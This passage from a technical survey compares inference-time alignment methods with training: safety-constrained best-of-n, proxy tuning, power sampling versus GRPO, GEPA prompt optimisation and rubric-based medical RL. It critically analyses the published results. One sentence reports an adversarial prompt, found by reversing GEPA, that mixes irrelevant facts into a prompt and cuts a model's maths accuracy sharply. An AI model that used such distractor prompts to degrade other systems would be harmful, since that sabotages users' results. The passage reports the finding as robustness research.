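The weight on harm climbs steeply near the end because the starting model rarely writes answers that are much safer. At −4.5, the weight is so high that helpfulness hardly affects the choice, and at −5 no weight is high enough. This is the same coverage limit as before, and Safe-RLHF can ease it because it changes the model itself.

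For the main comparison, Chittepu and colleagues set the limit for Llama at −4 and tested best-of-20, ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q, a value-function version of controlled decoding. They ran each method with three penalty weights: zero, LARA's value of 0.6, and an excessive 2.0. They compared these methods with two trained models, Safe-RLHF and SafeDPO (a variant of DPO that takes safety into account), on 1,024 BeaverTails prompts. A pair of public seven-billion-parameter models scored reward and cost separately, and GPT-4o-mini rated helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10.

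Both kinds of judge gave Safe-RLHF the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. They differed on the rest:

| | Reward and cost models | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 with LARA's price | Best training-free balance; more helpful than SafeDPO and competitive on harmlessness | About equal to SafeDPO |
| Best-of-20 with no price on harm | Highly harmful answers | Little different from the version with LARA's price |
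| ARGS and PARGS | Less helpful than the starting model, but more harmless | Poor helpfulness; harmlessness improves with λ |
| CD-Q | Less helpful than the starting model; most harmless of the token-level methods | Strongest token-level method |

Chittepu and colleagues prefer the reward and cost models to GPT-4o-mini for measuring the trade-off. Across all methods and values of λ, GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. They conclude that GPT-4o-mini largely fails to separate the two qualities, which would explain why its ratings barely changed with λ. This explanation is reasonable, but the reward and cost models may have a bias of their own, because they come from the group behind Safe-RLHF and BeaverTails. The choice of judge doesn't affect the finding that Safe-RLHF came first, but it does affect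 whether best-of-20 beats SafeDPO on helpfulness.

The ranking of the token-level methods matches the theory, since CD-Q is the only one trained to predict the future reward. But Chittepu and colleagues had to write their own version of CD-Q, and they used the same guidance weight, w = 2, for all three methods. Better tuning might have lifted some of them above the starting model. LARA's price is a sensible estimate for token-level methods, but it is exact only for methods that choose among complete answers.

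Once trained, the Safe-RLHF model also needed only one generation per answer, whereas best-of-20 with LARA needed 20 generations and 40 scorings, half of them by the cost model. But LARA lets a developer change the safety limit by recalibrating λ in minutes, while Safe-RLHF would need another training run. The experiments used small models and a single preference dataset, so the gap may be larger or smaller with other models and datasets.

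### Borrowing the difference between two small models

A developer who wants to align a very large model may already have a small one in two versions, before and after tuning. Proxy tuning and emulated fine-tuning add the difference between the small models' outputs to the large model's output:

guided logits = large untuned + (small tuned − small untuned)

Suppose the large model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The small model gives each token 0.5 before tuning, and gives them 0.2 and 0.8 after. Tuning has therefore multiplied the small model's probabilities by 0.4 and 1.6. Applying the same factors to the large model, and rescaling so the results sum to 1, gives about 0.27 and 0.73. Linear Alignment uses the same contrast, but with a prompted model instead of a tuned one. In *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2025) place these methods in the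 same family as GenARM and say that they differ mainly in how they estimate each token's reward.

The large model's weights never change, but the small tuned model has been through the whole alignment process, so the method still requires training, only on a smaller model. One small pair can guide any large model that shares its vocabulary. If the large model has 70 billion weights and the small ones have seven billion each, running the pair adds about 20% to the computation for each token. The guidance is limited by what the small model learned. If tuning did not change the small model's relative scores for two tokens, perhaps because it can't handle the question, the difference is zero and the large model gets no guidance in choosing between them.

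These methods can also improve the answers of a model that has already had preference training. Berdoz and colleagues trained models with DPO and compared ways of decoding from them. Their method, AAD, looks only at tokens the DPO model considers plausible and picks the one whose probability DPO raised by the largest factor. The table gives Llama 8B's average scores from a separate reward model.

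| Preference dataset | Before DPO | After DPO | Best-of-2 | Emulated fine-tuning | AAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.27 | 2.22 |
| Argilla | 1.72 | 2.55 | 3.16 | 4.65 | 5.90 |
| HH-RLHF | −1.13 | −1.08 | −0.91 | −0.98 | −0.34 |
| Nectar | 1.17 | 2.12 | 2.64 | 3.30 | 3.70 |

Emulated fine-tuning scored higher than the DPO model in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, and AAD scored higher still. Berdoz and colleagues attribute this to the reference model's biases, which even a perfectly trained model keeps. In the first three-answer example, for instance, answer A stayed the most likely after training. Looking at what training changed removes much of that bias.

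However, the DPO baseline was weak. Berdoz and colleagues trained it on only a tenth of the available preference data to simulate a shortage, and on UltraChat it barely improved on its starting model. The reward model that scored the results was trained on the full dataset, so it may share some of the DPO model's biases. On AlpacaEval, an outside test, AAD beat ordinary decoding from the DPO model 77% of the time for Llama 8B trained on the Skywork dataset, but only 44% of the time for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Nectar.

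## Power sampling: reasoning from a base model compared with reinforcement learning

Most of the methods so far use something outside the base model to define a good answer, such as a principle, a few examples or a reward model. Power sampling uses only the probabilities that a base model assigns to its own answers. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) reports that it comes close to reinforcement learning and sometimes beats it. The comparison is with a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers, not with RLHF, so a match is evidence about problem-solving ability and not directly about human preferences.

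### GRPO and checkable answers

Karan and Du compare power sampling with models trained using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then adjusts the model's weights to make answers with positive values more likely and answers with negative values less likely.

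If two of eight answers are correct, the average score is 0.25, each correct answer gets a value of 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This training, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, needs no preference data but works only where a program can check the answer.

### The power distribution

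Power sampling aims to draw answers from

p_α(y|x) = p(y|x)^α / Z_α(x)

where p(y|x) is the base model's probability for the whole answer y, α is a number above one, and Z_α(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Raising probabilities to a power widens the gaps between them. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Researchers call this distribution sharpening.

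Developers already sharpen more simply by lowering the temperature, which raises each *next-token* probability to a power and rescales at every step. Karan and Du prove that this gives different results from power sampling. Suppose a model can write three answers of two tokens each, and α = 2.

| Answer | Base model | Power distribution | Low temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
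| ba | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| bb | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

The base model starts with a 44% of the time and with b 56% of the time. Low-temperature sampling squares these two probabilities, which gives 0.194 and 0.314, so after normalization it starts with b 62% of the time. This lowers the probability of ab, the most likely answer and the only one that starts with a, from 44% to 38%. The power distribution squares the probabilities of whole answers. This gives 0.194 for ab and 0.078 for each of the two answers that start with b, or 0.157 together, so after normalization it starts with a 55% of the time.

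Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, use a toy arithmetic question to show why power sampling could help with reasoning. Their imaginary model guesses 60% of the time, and its guesses are right 55% of the time. Otherwise it plans its calculation and is right 95% of the time. Overall, it answers correctly 71% of the time. With α = 4, this rises to 74% at low temperature and 86% under the power distribution. Low temperature makes the model guess more often, while the power distribution makes it plan more often, because planning nearly always leads to one very likely answer. The example works because the most likely complete answer is also correct.

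### Rewriting the answer step by step

Like Z(x) in the RLHF formula, Z_α(x) is too hard to compute, so Karan and Du use Metropolis-Hastings, a Markov chain Monte Carlo method that doesn't need it. They set α to 4 and proceed as follows:

1. Extend the text by a block of 192 tokens, drawn from the base model at a temperature of 1/4.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far, and rewrite everything from there to the end of the block at the same low temperature.
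3. Accept the rewrite with the probability given below, or else restore the old version.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then move on to the next block.

The probability of accepting a rewrite is

min(1, [p(new)^α · q(old)] / [p(old)^α · q(new)])

where q is the probability that the low-temperature model would write that version from the chosen position. In the two-token example, a rewrite from ba to ab has a ratio of 2, so the sampler always accepts it. It accepts the reverse change only half the time. These unequal rates turn low-temperature samples into samples from the power distribution, provided there are enough rewrites.

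Karan and Du estimate that the procedure generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for an average MATH500 answer of 679 tokens. Their formula is an approximation that suits long answers, and adding up its terms for a four-block answer gives about 14 times as many, roughly the computation of best-of-14. The rewrites also have to run one after another, so the user waits longer than for 14 parallel samples.

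### The reported results

Karan and Du's GRPO models were trained on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, the dataset that MATH500 comes from. The table shows the percentage of single answers that were correct on the first three tests and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, unaided | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.6 |
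| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.1 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unaided | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.1 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.6 |
| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, unaided | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 | 14.8 |
| Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 | 18.2 |
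| Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 | 17.7 |
| GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 | 16.7 |

On the two Qwen models, GRPO leads by three to four points on mathematics, the subject it trained on. Power sampling leads on programming by 3.6 and 6.1 points, or six and ten problems out of 164. These gaps are small enough to support Karan and Du's claim that the two methods perform almost equally. Low temperature alone accounts for about three quarters of power sampling's gain on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and over three fifths with Qwen2.5-7B, so the rewriting adds less than a comparison with the unaided model suggests. The two Qwen models also have identical unaided scores on HumanEval and GPQA, which may be a copying error.

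The Phi results are much weaker evidence. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct is instruction-tuned, although Karan and Du list it among their base models. Its GRPO training also seems to have failed, since it gained less than a point in mathematics and lost eight in programming. Power sampling's 59.8-point lead over GRPO on HumanEval therefore reflects that training run more than the sampler.

### Faster versions and a rerun

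Ji and colleagues avoid the repeated rewriting. They prove that the power distribution's exact next-token rule is the low-temperature rule with one extra factor:

p_α(v|s) ∝ p(v|s)^α · ζ(v)

Here s is the text so far, v is a candidate token, and ζ(v) is the sum of p^α over every way of continuing after v. In the two-token example, ζ is 1 after a and 0.5 after b. The factor ζ plays the same role as the average V in reward-guided decoding. Ji and colleagues estimate ζ by sampling eight continuations of each of the eight most likely candidates at each step.

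They claim more than ten times lower latency than Karan and Du's sampler, but that figure describes the best cases. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the time per problem fell from 2.5 minutes to 0.22. The smallest improvement was on GPQA with DeepSeek-Math-7B, from 0.63 minutes to 0.25.

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, keep the rewriting but concentrate it where the model is unsure. They measure the entropy of each next-token distribution, which is near zero when one token is almost certain and high when several are plausible. Their sampler skips any block without a high-entropy token. In the other blocks, it starts its rewrites just before the uncertain tokens and generates five versions at a time. The largest speed-up was 12.6-fold, on HumanEval. *Power-SMC* (2026) instead extends many partial answers in parallel, periodically dropping some and duplicating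 others.

Guo and colleagues also reran Karan and Du's sampler eight times on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gives the best check on the original numbers.

| Method, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power sampling, as published | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Power sampling, average of eight reruns | 72.1 | 55.1 | 33.9 |
| Scalable Power Sampling | 75.8 | 60.4 | 40.9 |
| Power-SMC | 74.2 | 58.5 | 34.9 |
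| Entropy-guided, best single run | 75.8 | 62.2 | 42.4 |
| Entropy-guided, best eight-run average | 74.6 | 57.9 | 36.3 |
| Majority vote among 16 answers | 78.9 | 59.1 | 38.4 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

The reruns score two to five points below the published figures, which widens GRPO's lead on MATH500 from 3.7 points to 6.4. GRPO's scores have not been rechecked in this way and might fall too. Averaging also lowers the entropy-guided scores, by six points on GPQA. The setting that averages 74.6 on MATH500 is only 1.1 times as fast as the original sampler, so a developer has to choose between the best accuracy and the best speed.

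On MATH500, a plain majority vote among 16 ordinary answers beats every version of power sampling and slightly exceeds GRPO, but not on every model. With Qwen2.5-7B, Ji and colleagues measured 67.0 for voting and 70.8 for their sampler. On DeepSeek-Math-7B, GRPO beat every training-free method in both mathematics and programming, so power sampling's advantage on programming doesn't hold for every model either.

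### Harder problems and a stronger rival

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Karan and Du's sampler with GRPO models that they trained on a larger set of problems. They allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens and added problems from AIME, a harder competition. Their ordinary sampling used a temperature of 0.6, which already sharpens the model's distribution slightly.

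| Test and base model | Always the top token | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen3-4B | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| MATH500, Qwen3-8B | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| MATH500, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.8 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
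| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

On MATH500, power sampling still helps, but GRPO scores about ten points higher on every model. On AIME, power sampling brings no consistent gain. Zhang and colleagues found that it also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%.

Zhang and colleagues' stronger GRPO training probably explains much of the difference between their result and Karan and Du's. Karan and Du's GRPO model wrote MATH500 answers averaging 671 tokens, against 600 for its base model. Zhang and colleagues' 4B model wrote AIME answers of 6,504 tokens after GRPO, twice as long as before, and reconsidered its steps far more often. It had learned to work through problems differently, and sharpening the base model did not reproduce this. Power sampling therefore matched a modest GRPO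 run on moderately difficult problems, which does not show that it matches reinforcement learning in general.

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) found a similar pattern. With two models with three billion parameters each, power sampling improved on ordinary sampling and was sometimes competitive with reinforcement learning on easier mathematics. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, it scored below ordinary sampling on AIME and HMMT, two hard mathematics competitions, while reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers did best.

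### Likelihood as the reward

Power sampling has no reward model, but it does have an implicit reward. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, show that the power distribution is the optimum of the RLHF objective for the reward

r(x, y) = β(α − 1) · log p(y|x)

Substituting this into the formula for π*, with the base model as the reference, gives p · p^(α−1), or p^α. Power sampling aims for the distribution that reinforcement learning would produce if the reward model gave high scores to outputs to which the base model already assigns high probability.

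Talwar and colleagues also doubt that the samplers reach this target. In their tests, Karan and Du's sampler at high α behaved like a hill-climber, accepting rewrites almost entirely because they were more likely. A simple search that periodically kept and copied the most likely partial answers reproduced most of the gains. Training a model to match the power distribution closely beat low-temperature sampling on only some models and tests. The benefit therefore seems to come more from finding likely answers than from sampling the exact distribution.

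Likelihood is a flawed measure of quality, partly because it favours short answers. Every token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. A hasty ten-token answer with a probability of 0.8 per token has a probability of 0.107, while a careful 200-token answer with 0.98 per token has 0.018. The hasty answer is six times as likely, and raising both probabilities to the power α = 4 makes it about 1,400 times as likely.

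Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to maximise likelihood. Its MATH500 score peaked at 63.5 during training and fell to 19.6 by the end. When they trained it on correct answers instead, the score reached 66.9 and stayed there. Karan and Du's sampler did not shorten the model's answers, perhaps because ten rewrites per block are too few to get close to its target distribution.

Sharpening can also make a majority vote less accurate. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, replaced eight ordinary answers with eight from a power sampler and took the most common result. Scores fell in seven of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18.5 points. For example, three different correct solutions might each have a probability of 0.2 and one wrong solution 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 scattered. The correct result wins an ordinary vote with 60%. With α =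 4, its share drops to 37%, because the wrong solution is the most likely single solution. Yang and colleagues found that the vote can get worse even when the average share of correct answers rises, if the most probable wrong answer gains more.

### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen?

Karan and Du designed power sampling to test the theory that reinforcement learning adds no new reasoning ability but makes a model more likely to give solutions it could already find. They cite Yue and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that trained models use reasoning that already has a high probability under the base model.

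Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. On a single attempt, the trained model averages 45%, compared with 5% for the base model. With 64 attempts, the base model has a 96% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model still solves only the first. Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal, with base models catching up at large k.

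Karan and Du found signs of the same loss of variety. On MATH500, GRPO's pass@k levelled off as k grew, while power sampling beat GRPO at every k above one and matched the base model at the largest k. Ji and colleagues found that 83.3% of final answers were repeats across eight attempts at each problem with GRPO, compared with 62.5% with their own sampler.

Pass@k is an imperfect measure of ability because it counts correct final answers reached by faulty reasoning. On a four-option question, like those in GPQA, random guessing has a 99% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. The reversal also depends on the model and its training. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, GRPO still led with 16 attempts, by 40.0% to 30.0% on AIME and by 94.7% to 82.9% on MATH500. They describe the question of whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities as unsettled, with papers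 from 2025 on both sides.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the source of GRPO's gain by running the base and trained models side by side. The base model wrote the answer, but they inserted the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This raised the base model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised its score to 13.2%. When they kept that opening but used the base model's own top token at each later disagreement, the score reached only 14.7%.

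These results partly support both sides. A base model that can write 96% of a good solution must already have most of the skills it needs. But most of the gain came from particular choices that the base model did not rank first, and making the model more confident in its own choices recovered little of that gain.

The two sides could also both be right about different questions. Reinforcement learning might produce only solutions that the base model could already write, and still use information that likelihood doesn't provide about which solutions are correct. Suppose a base model gives a correct answer 10% of the time, one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, and scattered errors the rest of the time. Raising these probabilities to the power α = 4 makes the wrong answer 16 times as likely as the correct one. Training with a reward for correctness would make the correct answer more likely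 instead. So even if training only brings out existing abilities, sampling by likelihood would not always replace it.

### From likely answers to preferred ones

Karan and Du suggest that power sampling could be useful well beyond problems with checkable answers, because it needs no checker. Its implicit reward favors answers that are likely under the base model, so it should work when people prefer those answers. Likely answers are often fluent, relevant and free of odd mistakes, which people like. But people sometimes prefer an answer that is unlikely under the base model, such as a correction of a popular myth, an admission of ignorance or an original joke.

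Suppose a question invites a common misconception, and a base model has three possible answers.

| Answer | Base model | Power distribution, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the misconception | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Corrects it | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Admits to not knowing | 0.10 | 0.001 |

Sharpening makes the model repeat the misconception almost every time. Increasing α cannot fix this because, as *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes, a larger α only increases the advantage of answers that are already more likely under the base model. A preference reward that put the correction three points above the other two answers would raise the correction's probability to 90% under the RLHF formula with β = 1. The base model already gives the correction nearly a third of the time, but power sampling has no signal that people prefer it.

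Researchers working on the faster versions recognise this limit. Ji and colleagues warn that their method could sharpen a base model's hazardous knowledge or biases as effectively as its mathematical ability. They recommend using it on models that have already had safety filtering or instruction tuning, so the method would still depend on alignment training. Guo and colleagues point out that uncertainty in open-ended dialogue often reflects freedom of style, so their reason for concentrating on uncertain tokens may not apply there.

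AlpacaEval 2.0 is the only one of Karan and Du's tests that measures general helpfulness, and its results are weak evidence that power sampling matches RLHF. Power sampling beats GRPO by 0.5, 1.0 and 0.9 percentage points, or between four and eight of the 805 questions. The GRPO models had trained only on mathematics, so their training had not taught them to write a better film review or email. Karan and Du included no model trained on preferences. They also raised the sampler's proposal temperature to 0.5 for this test because that improved its score. On Phi, the one instruction-tuned model, plain low-temperature sampling scored slightly higher than power sampling.

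Scores differ much more between models than between methods. Phi scored 14.8% unaided, while the two Qwen base models reached 2.9% and 8.6% with power sampling. Instruction tuning is a likely reason for Phi's lead, though the models also differ in other ways. Power sampling raised each Qwen model's win rate by about one and a half points. On the same test, URIAL raised Mistral-7B-v0.2's win rate by about five points with far less computation, using three examples to show the model what kind of answer people want.

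## Learned prompts and rubric training on specialised tasks

Lin and colleagues wrote URIAL's prompt by hand and kept it fixed. A developer can often do better by trying a prompt on real tasks, looking at what went wrong and revising it. Prompt optimisation automates this cycle by using a language model to make the revisions. It has beaten reinforcement learning on several specialised tasks. But in a study of medical advice, a model trained with reinforcement learning reached scores that the same model without this training seldom reached in 40 attempts.

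### GEPA: a prompt rewritten from its failures

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) optimises systems that call a language model in several steps, each with its own prompt. One of these systems answers questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. It searches, summarises what it finds, searches again and then answers.

GEPA starts with a simple prompt for each step and repeats this cycle:

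1. Pick a version of the system from a pool of good ones, and pick one of its prompts to revise.
2. Run the system on three training tasks. Record what the model wrote, the scores and any feedback in words, such as an error message or a list of articles that the search missed.
3. Show the record to a language model, and ask it to work out what went wrong and rewrite the prompt.
4. Run the new version on the same three tasks. If its score improves, add it to the pool and test it on a larger validation set.

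When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the version with the highest average validation score.

The prompt for the second search began as a one-line request for a query based on the question and a summary. GEPA's version is about a page long and tells the model to look for what the first search missed instead of rephrasing the question. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question asks about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

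GEPA keeps versions that do best on at least one validation task, because always revising the version with the best average could use its whole budget on one idea. Suppose version A solves tasks 1 and 2, version B solves only task 3, and version C solves only task 1. GEPA drops C because A also solves task 1. It keeps B, the only version that solves task 3, and revises A two thirds of the time and B one third. On four tasks, this approach raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best version.

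### The comparison with GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in the power sampling experiments, on six tests using Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. HotpotQA is the question-answering task described above. In HoVer, the system has to find every article needed to check a claim. IFBench tests whether it can follow precise instructions, such as mentioning a word at least three times. In PUPA, it has to get help from an outside model without revealing the user's personal details. The other two tests are in mathematics. A run is one attempt at a task, including its scoring.

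| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's runs | GRPO's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 | 24,000 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 | 24,000 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 | 24,000 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 | 24,000 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 | 24,000 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 | 24,000 |
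| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 | 24,000 |

GEPA learns from very few of its runs. On HotpotQA, each accepted prompt takes 300 validation runs, so the budget allows only about 21 accepted prompts. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA reached its best performance with 79 to 737 training runs, depending on the task.

Over 90% of GEPA's average lead over GRPO comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four tasks together, it leads by less than a point. Its lead on LiveBench-Math amounts to less than one question, and GRPO scored six points higher on AIME, a difference of nine correct answers in 150 attempts at 30 problems. The result is therefore strong for document-search tasks but much less clear elsewhere.

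The methods also received different information on those two search tasks. GEPA's editor was told which articles the system had failed to find, while GRPO received only a score. If a search misses an article about Madeira, the written feedback almost determines the next revision, but a low score only shows that the attempt went badly. Agrawal and colleagues regard this difference as the point of the method, since language carries more information than a number. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of feedback as well as prompt changes with weight changes.

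GRPO may also have been a weak baseline. After 24,000 runs, it had gained one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench. In most of the comparison, GRPO trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The published settings for multi-step systems accumulate gradients for 20 steps before each update. If these are full training steps, 500 steps produced only 25 updates. However, Agrawal and colleagues tuned several settings by hand, and they found a similar gap when they trained all the weights on a shorter version of HoVer.

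Prompts have a practical advantage when a developer cannot change the weights. GEPA raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 65.2, and the whole set of GEPA runs cost $86. Prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3-8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average, to 62.0. A developer could not transfer a weight update from one model to the other in this way.

A learned prompt can still overfit. IFBench's test questions use kinds of instruction that do not appear in its training data. A variant of GEPA that combines prompts from different versions scored 28.2 on the test questions, almost nine points below the original prompt. Small changes in wording can also lower scores sharply. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the objective and searched for a harmful prompt, they found one that cut GPT-5 Mini's AIME score from 76% to 10% just by mixing irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile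 and dolphins with the formatting instructions.

Prompt optimisers have improved since then. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) gives the whole search to an AI agent, which decides what to test and when to return to an earlier prompt. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, this method scored higher than GEPA on every task tested, with the same number of calls to the model that uses the prompt. The agent also looks for signs of overfitting and picks the final prompt from the full history of the search instead of taking the one with the highest score.

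### Lessons stored as text

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) keeps GRPO's method of comparing several answers to the same question but updates a store of text instead of the model's weights. Training-Free GRPO asks the language model to explain why some answers were better, rather than giving each answer a numerical value. It then adds the lesson to the store, which the model reads before it answers the next question.

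Suppose a model gives four answers to a geometry problem, and the two wrong ones place a point outside the triangle. GRPO would make the wording and steps of the two correct answers more likely. Training-Free GRPO might store the advice "check that every point lies inside the figure". The model then tries that advice in its next group of answers and can revise it.

Both methods learn from task data without using gradients. GEPA's HotpotQA prompt depends on 150 training questions, 300 validation questions and thousands of scored runs. The learned information is stored as text that a person can read, edit or delete, and each answer needs only ordinary generation with a longer prompt. But a developer without good tasks and a reliable way to score them has little to optimise against.

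### InfiMed-ORBIT: reinforcement learning from a rubric

Medical advice has no single correct answer for a program to check, so *InfiMed-ORBIT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a rubric, a list of specific things that an answer should or should not do. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. A judge model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the sum of their points. This method is closer to RLHF than GRPO's mathematics training is, but it uses written criteria instead of a reward model fitted to preferences.

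In one test case, a user has severe daily mood swings a month after giving birth. The table shows four of the case's ten criteria, with the results before and after training.

| Criterion | Points | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to call emergency services if she has thoughts of harming herself or others | +10 | No | Yes |
| Recommends an appointment with the doctor who prescribes for her | +10 | No | Yes |
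| Suggests keeping a record of symptoms | +6 | No | Yes |
| Omits the advice about emergency services | −10 | Yes | No |
| Total for these four | | −10 | 26 |

The original answer was kind and reassuring, but it left out the advice that mattered most.

Wang and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with four billion weights. They collected 2,082 medical conversations and had another model, DeepSeek-R1, write about 12 criteria for each, guided by expert-written rubrics for similar cases. A physician reviewed the criteria for 60 cases and found 90.7% of the criteria clinically meaningful. The researchers then used GRPO to train the model on eight answers per conversation, with Qwen3-30B as the judge.

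They tested the result on HealthBench-Hard, 1,000 difficult cases from OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The score rose from 7.0 to 27.5. A run with about 28,000 training conversations reached 37.3, compared with 13.2 for GPT-4.1 and a published 46.2 for GPT-5. Most of the gain came from more complete answers. In the run that scored 27.5, the communication score fell from 57.5 to 45.3. In a related run, answers grew from about 560 tokens early in training to 2,288 by the end.

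### What 40 samples could recover

Wang and colleagues also asked whether sampling could replace this training. For each of the 2,082 training conversations, they drew 8 and then 40 answers from the starting model, and 40 from the trained model. Increasing the number of samples from 8 to 40 improved the starting model's results only marginally. They conclude that the starting model had reached a ceiling, and that training had added new behaviour rather than only making existing behaviour more frequent.

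One of their measures, the average score of the samples, cannot support this conclusion, because drawing 40 answers instead of 8 makes the average more precise but is not expected to raise it. The relevant measure is the score of the best answer in each set. For the starting model, these scores cluster around 0.65 out of 1, compared with more than 0.85 for the trained model.

For the sampling baseline, Wang and colleagues selected the answer that scored highest under the same judge and rubric used for the final result. The selector therefore could not make a mistake by the test's own standard, so poor selection cannot explain the ceiling. A real service would do worse because it would have no ready-made rubric for a new patient.

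The size of the gap is less certain. Wang and colleagues give about 0.65 for both the starting model's average answer and its best of 40, which would mean its answers hardly differed in quality. The trained model also had 40 attempts, but the useful comparison is between its single answer and the starting model's best. The trained model had a further advantage because it had trained with the same conversations, rubrics and judge. The sampling test did not use HealthBench-Hard, so it does not show how much of the rise from 7.0 to 27.5 on that benchmark the starting model could have achieved with best-of-40 sampling.

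If the ceiling is real, the model must be leaving out the same things every time, since sampling would gain much more if the omissions were random. Suppose an answer has 12 criteria to meet, and a model meets each one 60% of the time, independently of the others. An average answer would meet 7.2 criteria, but the best of 40 would meet about 10.6.

### How both results could hold

A consistent omission may be easy to correct with an instruction. If a model never mentions emergency services, sampling 40 answers will not help, but adding one line to the prompt might. The medical experiment therefore shows a limit of sampling from a fixed prompt, not that an optimised prompt would fail. Wang and colleagues compared their model with sampling, other models and supervised fine-tuning, but not with a prompt optimised against the same rubrics.

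A prompt's success depends partly on whether the missing behaviour fits in it. GEPA's advice about searching for the missing article applies to thousands of questions. The 25,020 medical criteria would take roughly 320,000 words, and almost none nearly duplicate criteria for other cases. But many reflect a few general habits, such as asking for missing details, warning about dangerous symptoms and admitting uncertainty. A prompt could state these habits, although the model would still have to work out what they require for each patient.

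Supervised fine-tuning offers some evidence that the habits are easy to demonstrate. Wang and colleagues trained the starting model to imitate answers from Baichuan-M2, a larger medical model. This raised its score on 200 test cases by 6.3 points, compared with 11.1 for rubric training. The 4.7-point difference could be due to chance (95% interval −1.2 to 10.5). Much of the improvement may therefore be possible without reinforcement learning, though both methods change the model's weights.

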